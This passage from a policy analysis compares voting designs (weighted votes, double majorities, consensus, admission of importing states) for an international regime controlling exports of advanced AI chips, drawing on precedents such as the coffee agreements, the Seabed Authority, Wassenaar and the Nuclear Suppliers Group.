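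A more basic difficulty is that Intelsat's members got votes in return for investing in a network they partly owned. A regime that only decides where chips may go has nothing comparable for its members to own, so it needs another measure of contribution.

### What chip votes could measure

| Weight by | Who gains most | The five listed states | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | The United States, Taiwan and other suppliers | Very few votes, mostly Malaysia's and Singapore's | Undervalues small firms that nobody can replace |
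| Purchases | The United States and other large buyers | A modest share that rises with their data centres | An invoice may not show where a chip ends up |
| Installed compute | The United States (about 75%), then China (about 15%) | Part of the remaining 10% | A refused licence lowers a country's vote |
| Population | India and China, with 17 to 18% each | About 7%, against 4% for the United States | Takes no account of any role in chips |

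Production most closely resembles the contributions that the IMF and Intelsat reward with votes, and supplier states would favour it as the measure. But different kinds of production are hard to combine into one total. ASML's sales are small beside Nvidia's, so a formula based on the value of production would give the Netherlands a few per cent of the votes, too few to block a decision that it could wreck by withdrawing. The Netherlands, like any state whose contribution is indispensable, will therefore want a veto rather than a share of the votes.

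Weighting votes by chip purchases would give more say to the states that the rules affect most, which fits the argument that a say should follow stakes. But the regime would need a rule for assigning purchases to countries. In its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore based on customers' billing addresses, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 per cent. Using billing addresses would have given Singapore one of the largest votes in the regime. Counting deliveries is better, but it still gives a country votes for chips that smugglers later take out of it. An auditor would have to subtract those chips, so the country's government would have a new reason not to look for smuggling, since finding it would reduce the country's vote.

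Installed compute raises a similar question of ownership, since an American cloud company's servers in Malaysia could count for either country. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the total, so it could decide alone at any ordinary threshold. At the IMF's 85 per cent, it would need either China or practically everyone else. The easiest partner for passing a chip control would then be the country the controls are mainly meant to restrain. A chip board could count only compute from before any restrictions, but that would not reduce the American share.

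Weighting votes by population has the strongest democratic justification, but it is the option least likely to be adopted. It would give Indonesia almost as many votes as the United States, and no supplier would hand over control on those terms. Population could realistically be only a small part of the weighting, like the 5 per cent in Forethought's plan.

The IMF's quotas are a ready-made compromise that every country on the November list has accepted, but they would serve importers badly. Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand together have 5.55 per cent of quotas, a little less than Germany alone.

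A mixed formula would be easier to defend. It might give most votes for production, a substantial minority for deliveries averaged over several years, and a fixed percentage as basic votes. Negotiators would also need to cap the largest share, as Intelsat did in 1973, and set the voting threshold just above the suppliers' combined votes. Even then, the lead supplier in the country-listing case would need the support of only one importer, and could offer it easier licences in exchange. Requiring several importers to agree would make such a deal harder to arrange. Some commodity agreements go further by giving exporters and importers equal blocs of votes.

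Weighted voting could be quick in the diversion case. At a threshold of 51 in the five-member example, the lead supplier and any one other member could cut off the suspect operator the same day. The other member would have to see some of the intelligence first, and Washington would probably show it to an ally that already receives US intelligence rather than to the country that hosts the data centre.

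## Separate majorities for exporters and importers

A double majority rule requires a majority in each of two groups, or by each of two counts. It lets exporters and importers each block a decision, so neither side can outvote the other. If a lead supplier needs only one importer's vote, it can win that vote by offering an easier licence, and a double majority makes such deals harder.

A supermajority rule requires more votes but not support from both exporters and importers. Suppose a chip body has 8 supplier states and 32 importing states, with one vote each. A two-thirds majority is 27 votes, so the importers could pass anything against all eight suppliers. A double majority requires a majority of each group, or at least 5 suppliers and 17 importers. A proposal could then pass with 22 votes, or fail with 36 if half of the suppliers opposed it. A double majority protects each side as a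 group but not individual states, so the other suppliers could still outvote the United States.

### Coffee quotas, 1962 to 1989

Coffee grows mostly in developing countries, and importing countries drink about three-quarters of it. Its price swings widely because new trees take three to five years to bear fruit, while growers harvest existing ones even when prices are low. From 1962, exporting and importing countries tried to steady the price through export quotas under four successive International Coffee Agreements. Pieterse and Silvis (1988) call the result a "consumer-supported producers' cartel" in *The World Coffee Market and the International Coffee Agreement*. From 1964, customs officers in importing countries had to turn away coffee from member countries if it had no certificate of origin. Foli (1995) traces US support partly to the Kennedy administration's fear that economic failure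 in Latin America would spread communism, in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*.

The *Accord international de 1983 sur le Café* (1983) set the voting rules in force when the quotas failed. Exporters as a group held 1,000 votes, and so did importers. Each member had up to five basic votes, plus a share of the rest based on the volume of coffee it had exported or imported over the previous four years. No member could hold more than 400 votes. Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority of the votes cast on each side, and the most important ones needed two-thirds on each side.

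With 400 votes, one large buyer could have blocked any two-thirds majority. The drafters guarded against this with repeat votes. If three or fewer members on one side defeated a proposal, the Council could hold a second vote within 48 hours. If two or fewer defeated it in the second vote, the Council could hold a third within 24 hours, and if only one member still objected, the proposal passed.

Much of the trouble over quotas was among the exporters. The 1962 quotas followed past shares of world exports, which favoured Brazil and Colombia over newer African producers. When frost and fire cut Brazil's exports in 1963, African exporters asked for larger quotas, and the organisation refused. Sales to countries that drank little coffee did not count against a quota, so exporters shipped large amounts there, and much of it went on to the United States and other traditional buyers as "tourist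 coffee". African governments justified this by saying their quotas were unfair. The episode counts against the claim that participation leads states to comply, because these governments had votes and still evaded the rules.

From 1968, quotas rose and fell with an indicator price, so members did not have to negotiate every change. They still had to agree on the starting quotas, and the quota system lapsed when they failed to do so for 1972–73, after the dollar's devaluation had cut exporters' real earnings. When quotas returned in 1976, a new formula allocated at least 70 per cent of the total by fixed shares and up to 30 per cent by each country's stocks, so exporters had a reason to pile up surplus coffee.

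By the late 1980s exporters were selling surplus coffee cheaply to non-members, and some of it came back into the regulated market. Foli reports that the organisation did not impose the agreement's penalties for exceeding a quota. American drinkers also wanted more gourmet coffee, but country-by-country quotas kept importers from buying enough of it. Brazil and the United States argued for more than a year, mainly over the cheap sales to non-members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact*. They did not agree, and the quotas ended in July 1989. Brazilian coffee fell from $1.15 a pound in June to $0.78 in July. The United States left the organisation in 1993.

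Neither side could impose its terms on the other, but deadlock hurt the exporters more. Without a decision there were no quotas, which suited American coffee companies and ruined the exporters' plans. The coffee agreement was also the most successful of the commodity agreements. Those for cocoa, sugar, natural rubber and tin had modest success at most, according to Coggins.

### Four chambers at the Seabed Authority

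The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. The United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) gives the Authority's Council 36 members and places most of them in one of four voting chambers.

| Seats | Members | Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals | Consumers |
| 4 | States from among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | Investors |
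| 4 | Major net exporters of the same minerals from mines on land | Producers |
| 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as island and landlocked states | Developing states |
| 18 | States chosen for regional balance | Developing states, if they are developing; otherwise none |

A proposal on a matter of substance needs two-thirds of the members voting, and it fails if a majority in any chamber votes against it. Three states in a chamber of four can therefore block a decision. A mining plan recommended by the Authority's expert commission, however, stands unless two-thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. Two of the four investors can therefore save a plan that everyone else opposes. If the Council does nothing for 60 days, the plan is normally approved.

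Members must try to reach consensus before they vote, and usually no vote follows. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes the Council extending three exploration contracts, one of them controversial, and mentions no vote. During the pandemic, the Council treated urgent proposals as adopted if nobody objected within 72 hours, according to the International Seabed Authority (2022). Members do vote to fill posts. According to Newsday, they elected a Secretary-General in 2024 by 79 votes to 34.

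The Law of the Sea Convention requires the Council to adopt mining rules by consensus, so the Authority's deadlock over them is poor evidence against chambers. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish the rules. They were still unfinished in July 2026, when 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause.

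The company had already turned to the United States, where in 2025 it sought permits for many of the same areas under a 1980 American law, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports. The United States never ratified the Convention, and its provisional membership of the Authority ended in 1998, although the 1994 agreement reserves a seat among the consumers for the country that then had the largest economy.

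### Two counts at the environment funds

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) funds environmental projects in developing countries. It began under the World Bank, where votes are based on each member's share of the capital, and developing countries demanded a different system. According to Down To Earth's *Caught in legal limbo*, one early proposal would have required majorities of both developed and developing countries, with a "last resort" vote on money that might have left donors a veto. Down To Earth's *The global environmental fiasco* reported that talks broke down in Cartagena in December 1993, but governments reached a deal three months later.

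Under that deal, if the GEF's Council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of both 60 per cent of the participating countries and countries that together have given 60 per cent of the contributions. Nobody has to classify states as donors or recipients. Developing countries can block a decision because they far outnumber rich ones, and rich countries can block one because they have given nearly all the money.

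The Multilateral Fund helps developing countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its executive committee has two fixed groups, one of seven developed countries and one of seven developing countries. A proposal needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each group to pass a vote.

Both funds seem to have managed without such votes. The GEF's Council decides by consensus, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)*. A 2023 draft decision on changing the GEF's founding text, *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility*, already contained the words "approves by consensus" five weeks before the meeting. Payton (2010) notes that almost all international organisations have formal voting rules but often decide without a vote. An unused rule can still matter, since a state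 that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle, but nobody can tell from a record of unanimous decisions how much influence the rule had.

### Who counts as an exporter of chips

Under the coffee agreement, a member was an exporter if it exported more coffee than it imported, and an importer if it imported more. It could change category on conditions that the Council accepted.

The same test gives misleading results for AI chips. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and the United States buys more of them than any other country, so the United States is an importer on customs figures. The Netherlands and Japan are also importers, because they buy finished AI chips, although they sell the machines and materials for making them. If negotiators also count ordinary chips and chipmaking machines, the Netherlands and Japan become exporters. Malaysia probably does too, because its factories assemble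 and test so many chips for foreign firms.

A better test counts a state as a supplier if others cannot replace its firms. The Netherlands and Japan would then be suppliers, and Malaysia an importer. Somebody would have to judge which firms are replaceable, and the answer will change as competitors catch up. Negotiators could name the suppliers in the founding text and require both suppliers and importers to approve later changes to the list.

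The voting system should also copy the Seabed Authority's rule that a state qualifying for several groups may represent only one. Without it, the United States could vote both as the leading supplier and as the largest buyer. The drawback is that the Dutch government would vote only as a supplier, even though Dutch data centres need American chips.

China is hard to place in either group because it both buys foreign chips and makes its own. If votes were weighted by trade, it could become one of the largest voters among the importers. Giving each importer one vote would leave China with no more weight than Thailand, but the United States might still insist on excluding it.

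### The country-listing case under a double majority

Suppose votes depend on trade, as they did for coffee, and the five countries that the United States wants to list hold 250 of the importers' 1,000 votes and all vote no. If everyone votes, the proposal needs 501 of the other 750 votes, or about two-thirds. If half of the 750 abstain, only 625 votes are cast, and the proposal needs 313 of the 375 that do not belong to the five, or 83 per cent. Abstentions helped to pass the IAEA's resolutions on Iran because few members voted no, but here they would help the five countries block the proposal. Voting on one country at a time would weaken that bloc, but winning a majority of importers would still be much harder than winning over a single importer willing to trade its support for something.

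If the importers rejected every listing, buyers in all five countries could go on importing chips without new licences. Some importers might accept a listing, because a country that competes with Malaysia for data centres gains when Malaysian buyers face restrictions. But any of them could be listed next, so they might well reject every one. The coffee agreement's repeat votes would not help, since they only overcome a lone objector. The United States would then probably fall back on American law, as The Metals Company did.

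Negotiators could plan for this with a sixty-day deadline like Intelsat's. After the deadline, the supplier could list a country on its own authority if the supplier published its evidence.

### Why suppliers would resist

A power to block decisions is most useful to those who prefer the status quo. GEF donors fear that others will spend their money badly, and they can prevent this by blocking proposals. Chip suppliers fear being unable to stop a dangerous export. The power to block new restrictions is of little use to them, since they can already choose not to impose any. A double majority would therefore take away suppliers' current power to restrict exports without buyers' consent and give them almost nothing in return. The bodies that use double majorities deal with coffee, minerals and environmental grants, and the United States did not become a full member even of the Seabed Authority.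 It therefore seems unlikely to let buyers veto measures that it considers vital to its security.

Supporters of a double majority can reply that it need not cover every decision. Exporters and importers could vote on the criteria for listing a country, such as how many chips must be diverted in a year and what the country must do to get off the list. Suppliers alone would still decide individual licences and emergency cut-offs, so the diversion case would never come to a joint vote. Importers might also accept criteria more readily than listings, because most would not yet know which countries would be listed.

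A supplier could get around such criteria by refusing Malaysian companies' applications one by one, without listing Malaysia. To prevent this, the criteria would have to treat repeated refusals as a listing, for example if the supplier turned down more than half of a country's applications in a year.

Suppliers could also refuse to agree to any criteria. The present rules would continue until they agreed, and Washington would have as little reason to hurry as American coffee companies had in 1989. Importing states would need to give suppliers a reason not to delay, most obviously by withholding their chip registers and inspection reports until the criteria take effect.

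## Consensus and the single-state veto

The other importers could still outvote Thailand under a double majority, but under consensus a decision passes only if no member objects, so Thailand could block it alone. The supplier groups already decide by consensus, and their record since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 shows how useful such a veto is.

### How the supplier groups decide

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members (Nuclear Suppliers Group, May 2026), and the Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 (Molnár, *General Debate Statement*, August 2026). Of the five countries on the US chip list, only Brazil belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and none belongs to Wassenaar.

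Both groups revise their control lists at an annual meeting of all members, the plenary. Technical experts prepare the changes, and the plenary adopts those to which nobody objects. The lists are not legally binding, but members make a political promise to write them into national law. In the nuclear group, each government can act when the plenary announces a change or wait for the IAEA to publish it, which happens every three years.

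Licensing stays national, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page calls each decision on a transfer "the sole responsibility" of the state that makes it. But the groups do share information about refusals. If one member of the nuclear group has refused to sell an item to a buyer, any other member considering the same sale consults it first, according to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025). This makes it harder for the buyer to find another supplier. Wassenaar members also report some of their refusals, usually every six months.

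A member may control more than the common list requires, so an objection can block a common rule but not another member's national rule.

### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose that each of n members objects to a proposal with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of a block = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Body | Members | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
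|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 suppliers in the imagined chip body | 8 | 8% | 15% | 34% |
| European Union | 27 | 24% | 42% | 75% |
| The whole chip body, with 32 importers | 40 | 33% | 55% | 87% |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | 34% | 57% | 88% |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | 38% | 62% | 91% |

A government that accepts 98 proposals out of 100 is hardly obstructive, yet 48 such governments would block most of what came before them.

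Governments do not decide independently. Allies tend to dislike the same proposals, so their objections overlap and the formula's figure is too high. If all 48 members of the nuclear group always objected together, the chance of a block would be only 2 per cent. Rivalry has the opposite effect, because a proposal may displease Moscow precisely because it suits Washington. If no two members ever objected to the same proposal, the chance would be 48 × 2 per cent, or 96 per cent.

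The formula also assumes that all members are equally likely to object. If 47 members objected 1 per cent of the time and one objected 49 per cent of the time, the average would still be 2 per cent, but the chance of a block would rise from 62 to 68 per cent. The formula probably overestimates the chance of a block in a group of friendly states, but it gives too low a figure for a group that includes one determined opponent, because the chance of a block can never be less than that member's own chance of objecting.

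### Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement since 2022

Wassenaar members keep their deliberations confidential, and the official statements record what passed but not who objected to what. The 2022 plenary was the first since 2019 because of the pandemic, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported only that work on the lists had "progressed".

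The 2024 plenary did add controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on the technology for making metal powders used in advanced 3D printing, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). Members also clarified an entry on coated wafers for chipmaking. A year later, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and dropped controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer mattered militarily. Neither statement mentions advanced AI chips or quantum computers.

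The 2026 plenary is due in December. The 2025 changes reached the EU's list only in November 2026, so anything the December meeting adopts will probably not appear there until late 2027.

The law firm Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) says that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since 2022, which is an overstatement because some were made in 2024. An explanatory text for the EU's 2025 list, which KPMG (2025) reproduces, says more carefully that the changes of 2024 were few because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult. Both accounts come from Russia's opponents, and no published record shows which proposals it blocked. The best guide to what it blocked is what other members later controlled without it, chiefly quantum computers, electronics that work at extremely low temperatures, advanced chips and the machines that make them.

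Membership size does not explain Wassenaar's trouble. Wassenaar has had 42 members since India joined in 2017. The Australia Group (2026), which covers chemical and biological goods and also works by consensus, has 42 countries and the EU as members, but not Russia. It recently tightened its control on machines that build DNA, lowering the threshold from chains of more than 1,500 bases to more than 500.

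The Nuclear Suppliers Group includes Russia. It failed to adopt a plenary statement in 2022, according to the European Leadership Network, a think tank, and Reitmann reports that members now share less information because some regard others as geopolitical competitors. The group's May 2026 presentation shows only one change to its control lists from the 2025 plenary, on turboexpanders, which chill gases to very low temperatures. Having only one change is weak evidence of obstruction, since nuclear technology changes slowly.

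### Matching controls outside the group

EU law made it hard to bypass Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement, because the Commission may add goods to the common EU list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under the supplier groups or a treaty. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the member states solved this on 23 May 2025, when all 27 told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments of their own. The Commission then put the items into a new "500 series" of EU-only entries. The states made the declaration "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Wassenaar itself had not adopted the commitments.

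They did it again in April 2026, and the longer list took effect on 20 November, a day after the new US chip rule. The 2025 entries already covered chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, including the H100. The new ones add data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with the most modern types of transistor. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 on 400 square millimetres has a density of 6 and needs a licence, but one with the same TPP on 500 square millimetres has a density of 4.8 and does not.

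Other countries have since adopted similar controls. Norway, which is outside the EU, copies the EU list into its own regulations, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026). South Korea has controlled advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since September 2026. Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) attributes the Korean additions to updates that the four supplier groups adopted, which is hard to reconcile with the EU's account of why it needed separate entries.

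In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave other countries an incentive to match its export controls. It began to require licences for quantum computers and certain chipmaking tools, but waived the requirement for countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

EU states can also impose controls alone or in smaller groups. Any state may put an item on its national list, and the others may then require licences for it too (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

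These arrangements got around the veto, but slowly. The EU list did not cover advanced AI chips until three years after the first US controls, and the 2026 additions took seven months to enter into force after the states' declaration. The EU's route also needed all 27 governments to agree. By the formula, moving from 42 members to 27 lowers the chance of a block only from 57 to 42 per cent, so Russia's absence helped more than the smaller membership. Importing states had no part in these arrangements. EU exporters can send eligible goods to the United States, Japan and seven other partners under a standing authorisation, while a buyer in Malaysia has to wait for a licence.

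Russia gained little. EU sanctions forbid the sale to Russia of anything on the EU list, so each addition automatically extends the ban.

### What consensus achieves

Consensus helps bring in reluctant states. The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group wanted France, a major supplier that had not joined the NPT, and France was unlikely to join a group in which competitors could outvote it on its reactor sales. Russia became a founding member of Wassenaar only a few years after the Cold War, during which the group's predecessor had tried to keep technology from Moscow. The first Wassenaar plenary broke off without agreement in April 1996, but the members resumed three months later and all 33 accepted the founding document.

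Each government also keeps full control of its own trade, so a parliament that would never let foreigners decide its export policy can accept a body whose decisions its own minister can veto.

Lists adopted by consensus tend to last because no member can remove an entry alone. Russia can block new controls but cannot undo old ones. States outside the groups also find it easier to copy a list that rivals have accepted than one written by a single bloc. Molnár calls the Wassenaar lists a public good and says the group holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries.

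States that agree on a text can still disagree about what it means. The nuclear group's guidelines allow exports that would otherwise break its conditions if they are essential to a reactor's safety, or if the supply agreement predates the requirement that the buyer open all its nuclear sites to inspection. Russia claimed both exceptions for sales to India between the late 1990s and 2007, and China claimed the one for older agreements when it supplied reactors to Pakistan. Other members found the evidence weak, but the group could not rule against either state without that state's consent.

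### Ways around one objector

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which brought together the countries of both Cold War blocs, adopted a rule known as consensus minus one in January 1992. If a state was responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the others could act without its consent. They could take only political steps that applied outside its territory. In July 1992 they used the rule to suspend Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro.

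An export-control group could go further and ignore any lone objector, whether or not it had violated anything. If each of 48 members independently objected 2 per cent of the time, requiring at least two objectors would cut the chance of a block from 62 to 25 per cent. But a state could still block a decision with one ally's support, and in the Nuclear Suppliers Group Russia could turn to Belarus or China. Neither belongs to Wassenaar, so the rule would have a better chance of working there. In either group, members would have to adopt the rule by consensus, and Russia would have no reason to agree. The best time to adopt such a rule is when a group is founded, before members know who the lone objector will be.

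Constructive abstention comes from EU foreign policy. A state that dislikes a decision may abstain with a formal declaration. It then need not apply the decision, but it accepts that the EU is bound by it and must not obstruct it. The decision fails if the abstainers make up at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the EU's population. Cyprus abstained in this way in 2008 when the EU sent a police and justice mission to Kosovo.

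For export controls, the effect of an abstention depends on which state abstains. A control on lithography machines would lose little if Portugal did not apply it, because Portugal makes none, but it would be worthless if the Netherlands did not. In a chip regime, an abstaining importer could still do harm because smugglers could re-export chips from its territory, so negotiators would have to exclude resale rules from the opt-out.

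Under reverse consensus, a decision stands unless everyone agrees to reject it. This suits reviewing licence refusals better than writing lists, because using it for lists would turn almost every proposal into a rule.

### A chip regime run by consensus

Consensus would give an importing state more power than any seat formula. On a board like the IAEA's, Thailand would have one vote in 35 at best. In the five-member example of weighted voting, the smaller importer had 9 per cent of the voting power at either threshold. Under consensus, a proposal passes only if all five members agree, so each member is critical and has 20 per cent of the power. The drawback is that only one of the 32 possible combinations of votes passes a proposal, compared with 16 at a threshold of 51.

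The usefulness of a veto to an importer depends on what happens when members fail to agree. If the regime copied Wassenaar, suppliers could still impose national controls. Malaysia could keep its name off the common list, and BIS could require licences for chip exports to Malaysia the next day. The veto would protect Malaysia only if the suppliers had promised not to restrict chips without the body's approval.

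Suppliers who had made such a promise would soon want to escape it, because importers' vetoes would make new restrictions much harder to pass. Suppose that, in the body of 8 suppliers and 32 importers, each supplier independently objects to a new restriction 2 per cent of the time and each importer 5 per cent, a modest figure for states that the restriction might hit. The chance that at least one state blocks the restriction is then 84 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if the 8 suppliers met alone.

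Supplier states might not formally leave a forum that gave importers a veto. No state has left the Wassenaar Arrangement over Russia's objections. Its members still attend and update the entries on lasers and parachutes, while the EU and others deal with chips elsewhere. Chip suppliers could bypass a forum more easily, since a handful of states control the essential steps of production, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have already made one deal on chip controls without a forum. The importers would then have a veto over a list that no longer decided the important controls.

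#### The country-listing case

A proposal to list five member states would draw objections from all five. Consensus minus one would not help, because it overrides only one objection. Voting on one country at a time would help only a little, because the five could agree to block each other's listings. Even if all five lost their votes, the other 35 members would still block the proposal about half the time if each had an independent 2 per cent chance of objecting.

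Consensus also makes a listing hard to reverse. If the members agreed to list Malaysia, any one of them could block its removal, including a neighbour that competes with it for data centres. To prevent this, the founding text would have to let a listing lapse unless the members agreed to renew it.

Consensus is better suited to setting the criteria for listing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has agreed on criteria by consensus for ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses. Under its guidelines, licensing officers are to consider, among other things, whether the buyer's country has effective export controls. Importers could insist that any comparable test for chips count seizures and prosecutions as evidence of good enforcement, since a country that looks harder for smugglers will find more of them. The talks might take years, and the suppliers' present rules would apply in the meantime.

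#### The diversion case

Forty governments cannot reach consensus within a week to cut off chip shipments to one data centre, and trying would warn its operator. The state hosting the data centre could also veto the decision, either because it doubts the evidence or because it wants to protect a local company. The supplier groups avoid this problem by leaving licensing decisions to each member state. If chip exports worked the same way, the United States would stop the shipments under its own law.

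A consensus body could still help once BIS had refused the operator. Other members would receive a notice, like those used in the nuclear group, asking them to consult Washington before selling the operator the same chips. This would close off resellers in Singapore or Japan. Wassenaar's usual six-monthly reports would be far too slow. The notice would have to go only to the few governments whose companies could plausibly supply the operator, and it would work only if they trusted one another with it.

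## Admitting importing states to supplier groups

Governments share refusal notices only with partners they trust, and an importing state could try to become such a partner by joining the group that controls its purchases. The new member adopts the group's control lists and guidelines, enforces them at its own borders and gains a vote, which amounts to a veto because the group decides by consensus. India is the fullest example, as it now belongs to three of the four supplier groups, though not to the oldest, which was formed in response to India's nuclear test.

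### Membership, adherence and certification

A state can also follow a group's rules without joining, which diplomats call adherence. Or it can gain access to goods by meeting a standard that another party checks, which amounts to certification.

| Status | What the state takes on | What it gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | The group's lists and guidelines, and a duty to share information | A vote, but no right to buy | India in the Wassenaar Arrangement since 2017 |
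| Adherence | The same lists and guidelines, by its own declaration | Briefings on changes, but no vote | Kazakhstan and the missile regime |
| Certification | A standard that others set and check | Permission to buy, but no vote | A nuclear buyer whose sites are all open to the IAEA |

The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime state that joining does not entitle a country to another member's technology. A certified buyer, by contrast, receives the goods, but others can change the certification standard without consulting it.

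Singapore and Malaysia are already close to being adherents. Both base their national control lists largely on those of the supplier groups, though they belong to none of the four.

### India's nuclear waiver

From 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group required buyers without recognised nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India had stayed outside the NPT and kept a weapons programme, so it could buy almost no nuclear goods from the group's members. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to change this. India would separate its civilian sites from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors, keep its moratorium on nuclear tests, and follow the guidelines of the nuclear and missile groups. India had passed a new export-control law the month before.

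The group then had 45 members, all of whom had to approve the waiver. Their first meeting, in August 2008, ended without agreement. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand led the states that wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested another nuclear weapon, and wanted to bar sales of uranium enrichment technology. They accepted the waiver at a second meeting, on 6 September, for three reasons. India's foreign minister publicly repeated the promises not to test and not to spread enrichment technology. The drafters tied the waiver to those promises in general terms, without an automatic cut-off. American officials, up to the president, also pressed reluctant governments by telephone.

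The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 waiver let India buy nuclear supplies but gave it no vote in the group. The waiver included a request that the group's chair consult India about changes to the guidelines, so that India could keep following them. But in 2011 the group adopted criteria for enrichment and reprocessing exports that included membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which closed off a trade the waiver had left open. India objected but could not block the change.

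Even so, India benefited greatly from the waiver. It bought uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan, France and Canada. Its reactors had run at about half their capacity in 2008–09 for lack of fuel, but reached about 80 per cent four years later. Growing domestic uranium production explains part of the rise.

### Three admissions and one refusal

India joined the missile regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. Italy had reportedly blocked its entry to the missile regime in October 2015 because India was still holding an Italian marine accused of killing two fishermen. The marine went home in May 2016, and India joined the next month. Any importing state applying to a group that admits members by consensus can face similar pressure over an unrelated dispute.

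Members of the missile regime have a presumption against exporting rockets, missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. India and Russia had kept their jointly made BrahMos cruise missile just below that range, but in March 2017, after India had joined the regime, they tested a version that flew about 450 kilometres. The regime's rules are the same for sales to members and non-members, so the change came from how members treat one another in practice. India's order of 31 large American drones in 2024 is weaker evidence that membership helped, because Washington had relaxed its own reading of the rules for slow-flying drones.

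India's largest gain in ordinary trade came from US law. In August 2018 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved India into the category with the widest access to sensitive goods without individual licences, alongside close US allies. It cited India's membership of three supplier groups, though none of them had asked for the change. Joining the Australia Group made less difference, since India had already put most of that group's chemicals on its own control list, but membership made Indian firms look like safer trading partners.

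The nuclear group has still not admitted India. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan, also outside the NPT, applied about a week later. At the plenary in Seoul that June, the United States treated NPT membership as one factor to weigh, while China treated it as a condition of entry. China said the group should agree on criteria for all non-NPT states before considering individual applicants. Several other members also wanted criteria. Pakistan's application made agreement harder, because India, once admitted, could have vetoed Pakistan's entry indefinitely. In May 2026 the group had 48 members, as it had in 2016, and India's nuclear trade still relied on the waiver.

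China belongs to the nuclear group but to none of the three groups that admitted India. It joined the nuclear group in 2004 and applied to the missile regime the same year. It had promised since the early 1990s to follow the regime's guidelines and had issued a matching control list in 2002, but the members rejected its application. The United States and others doubted that Beijing controlled its companies, several of which Washington had punished for missile-related sales to countries such as Iran and Pakistan. A state can therefore adopt the right rules and still be refused because of its enforcement record. The United States also lobbied for India but not for China.

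### Arguments for and against new members

Supporters of wider membership argue that states enforce rules better when they have helped to write them. India's record only partly supports this. It passed its export control law in 2005 and aligned its lists with those of the supplier groups before it joined any of them, so the prospect of admission seems to have motivated much of the change. After joining, it took part fully and chaired the Wassenaar plenary in 2023. But in October 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on more than a dozen Indian firms for supplying Russia's war effort. The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves each sale to the exporting government and does not commit members to refuse Russia, so India had not broken a promise. A chip group that wanted Malaysia to stop sales to particular Chinese companies would have to write that duty into its rules.

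Opponents point out that a vote is hard to take back. A supplier can withdraw a licence or a certificate in a day, but expelling a member from a consensus group requires a consensus that its allies can block, as Russia's continued membership of Wassenaar shows. China's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 looked like a gain for non-proliferation, but in 2016 China blocked India's application. One remedy is to make a new member's vote provisional, so that it lapses after three years unless the other members confirm it.

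A larger group also agrees less often. Under the earlier assumptions, adding the five listed states to eight chip suppliers would raise the chance of a blocked restriction from 15 to about 34 per cent. The nuclear group accepted that risk because many countries can make nuclear-related goods, and a seller left outside can undercut those inside. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each dual-use item on the nuclear group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Chip suppliers therefore have little need for importing states' help in controlling production. They do need that help to stop diversion, but may try to get it by offering only a supply of chips in return.

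### Pax Silica

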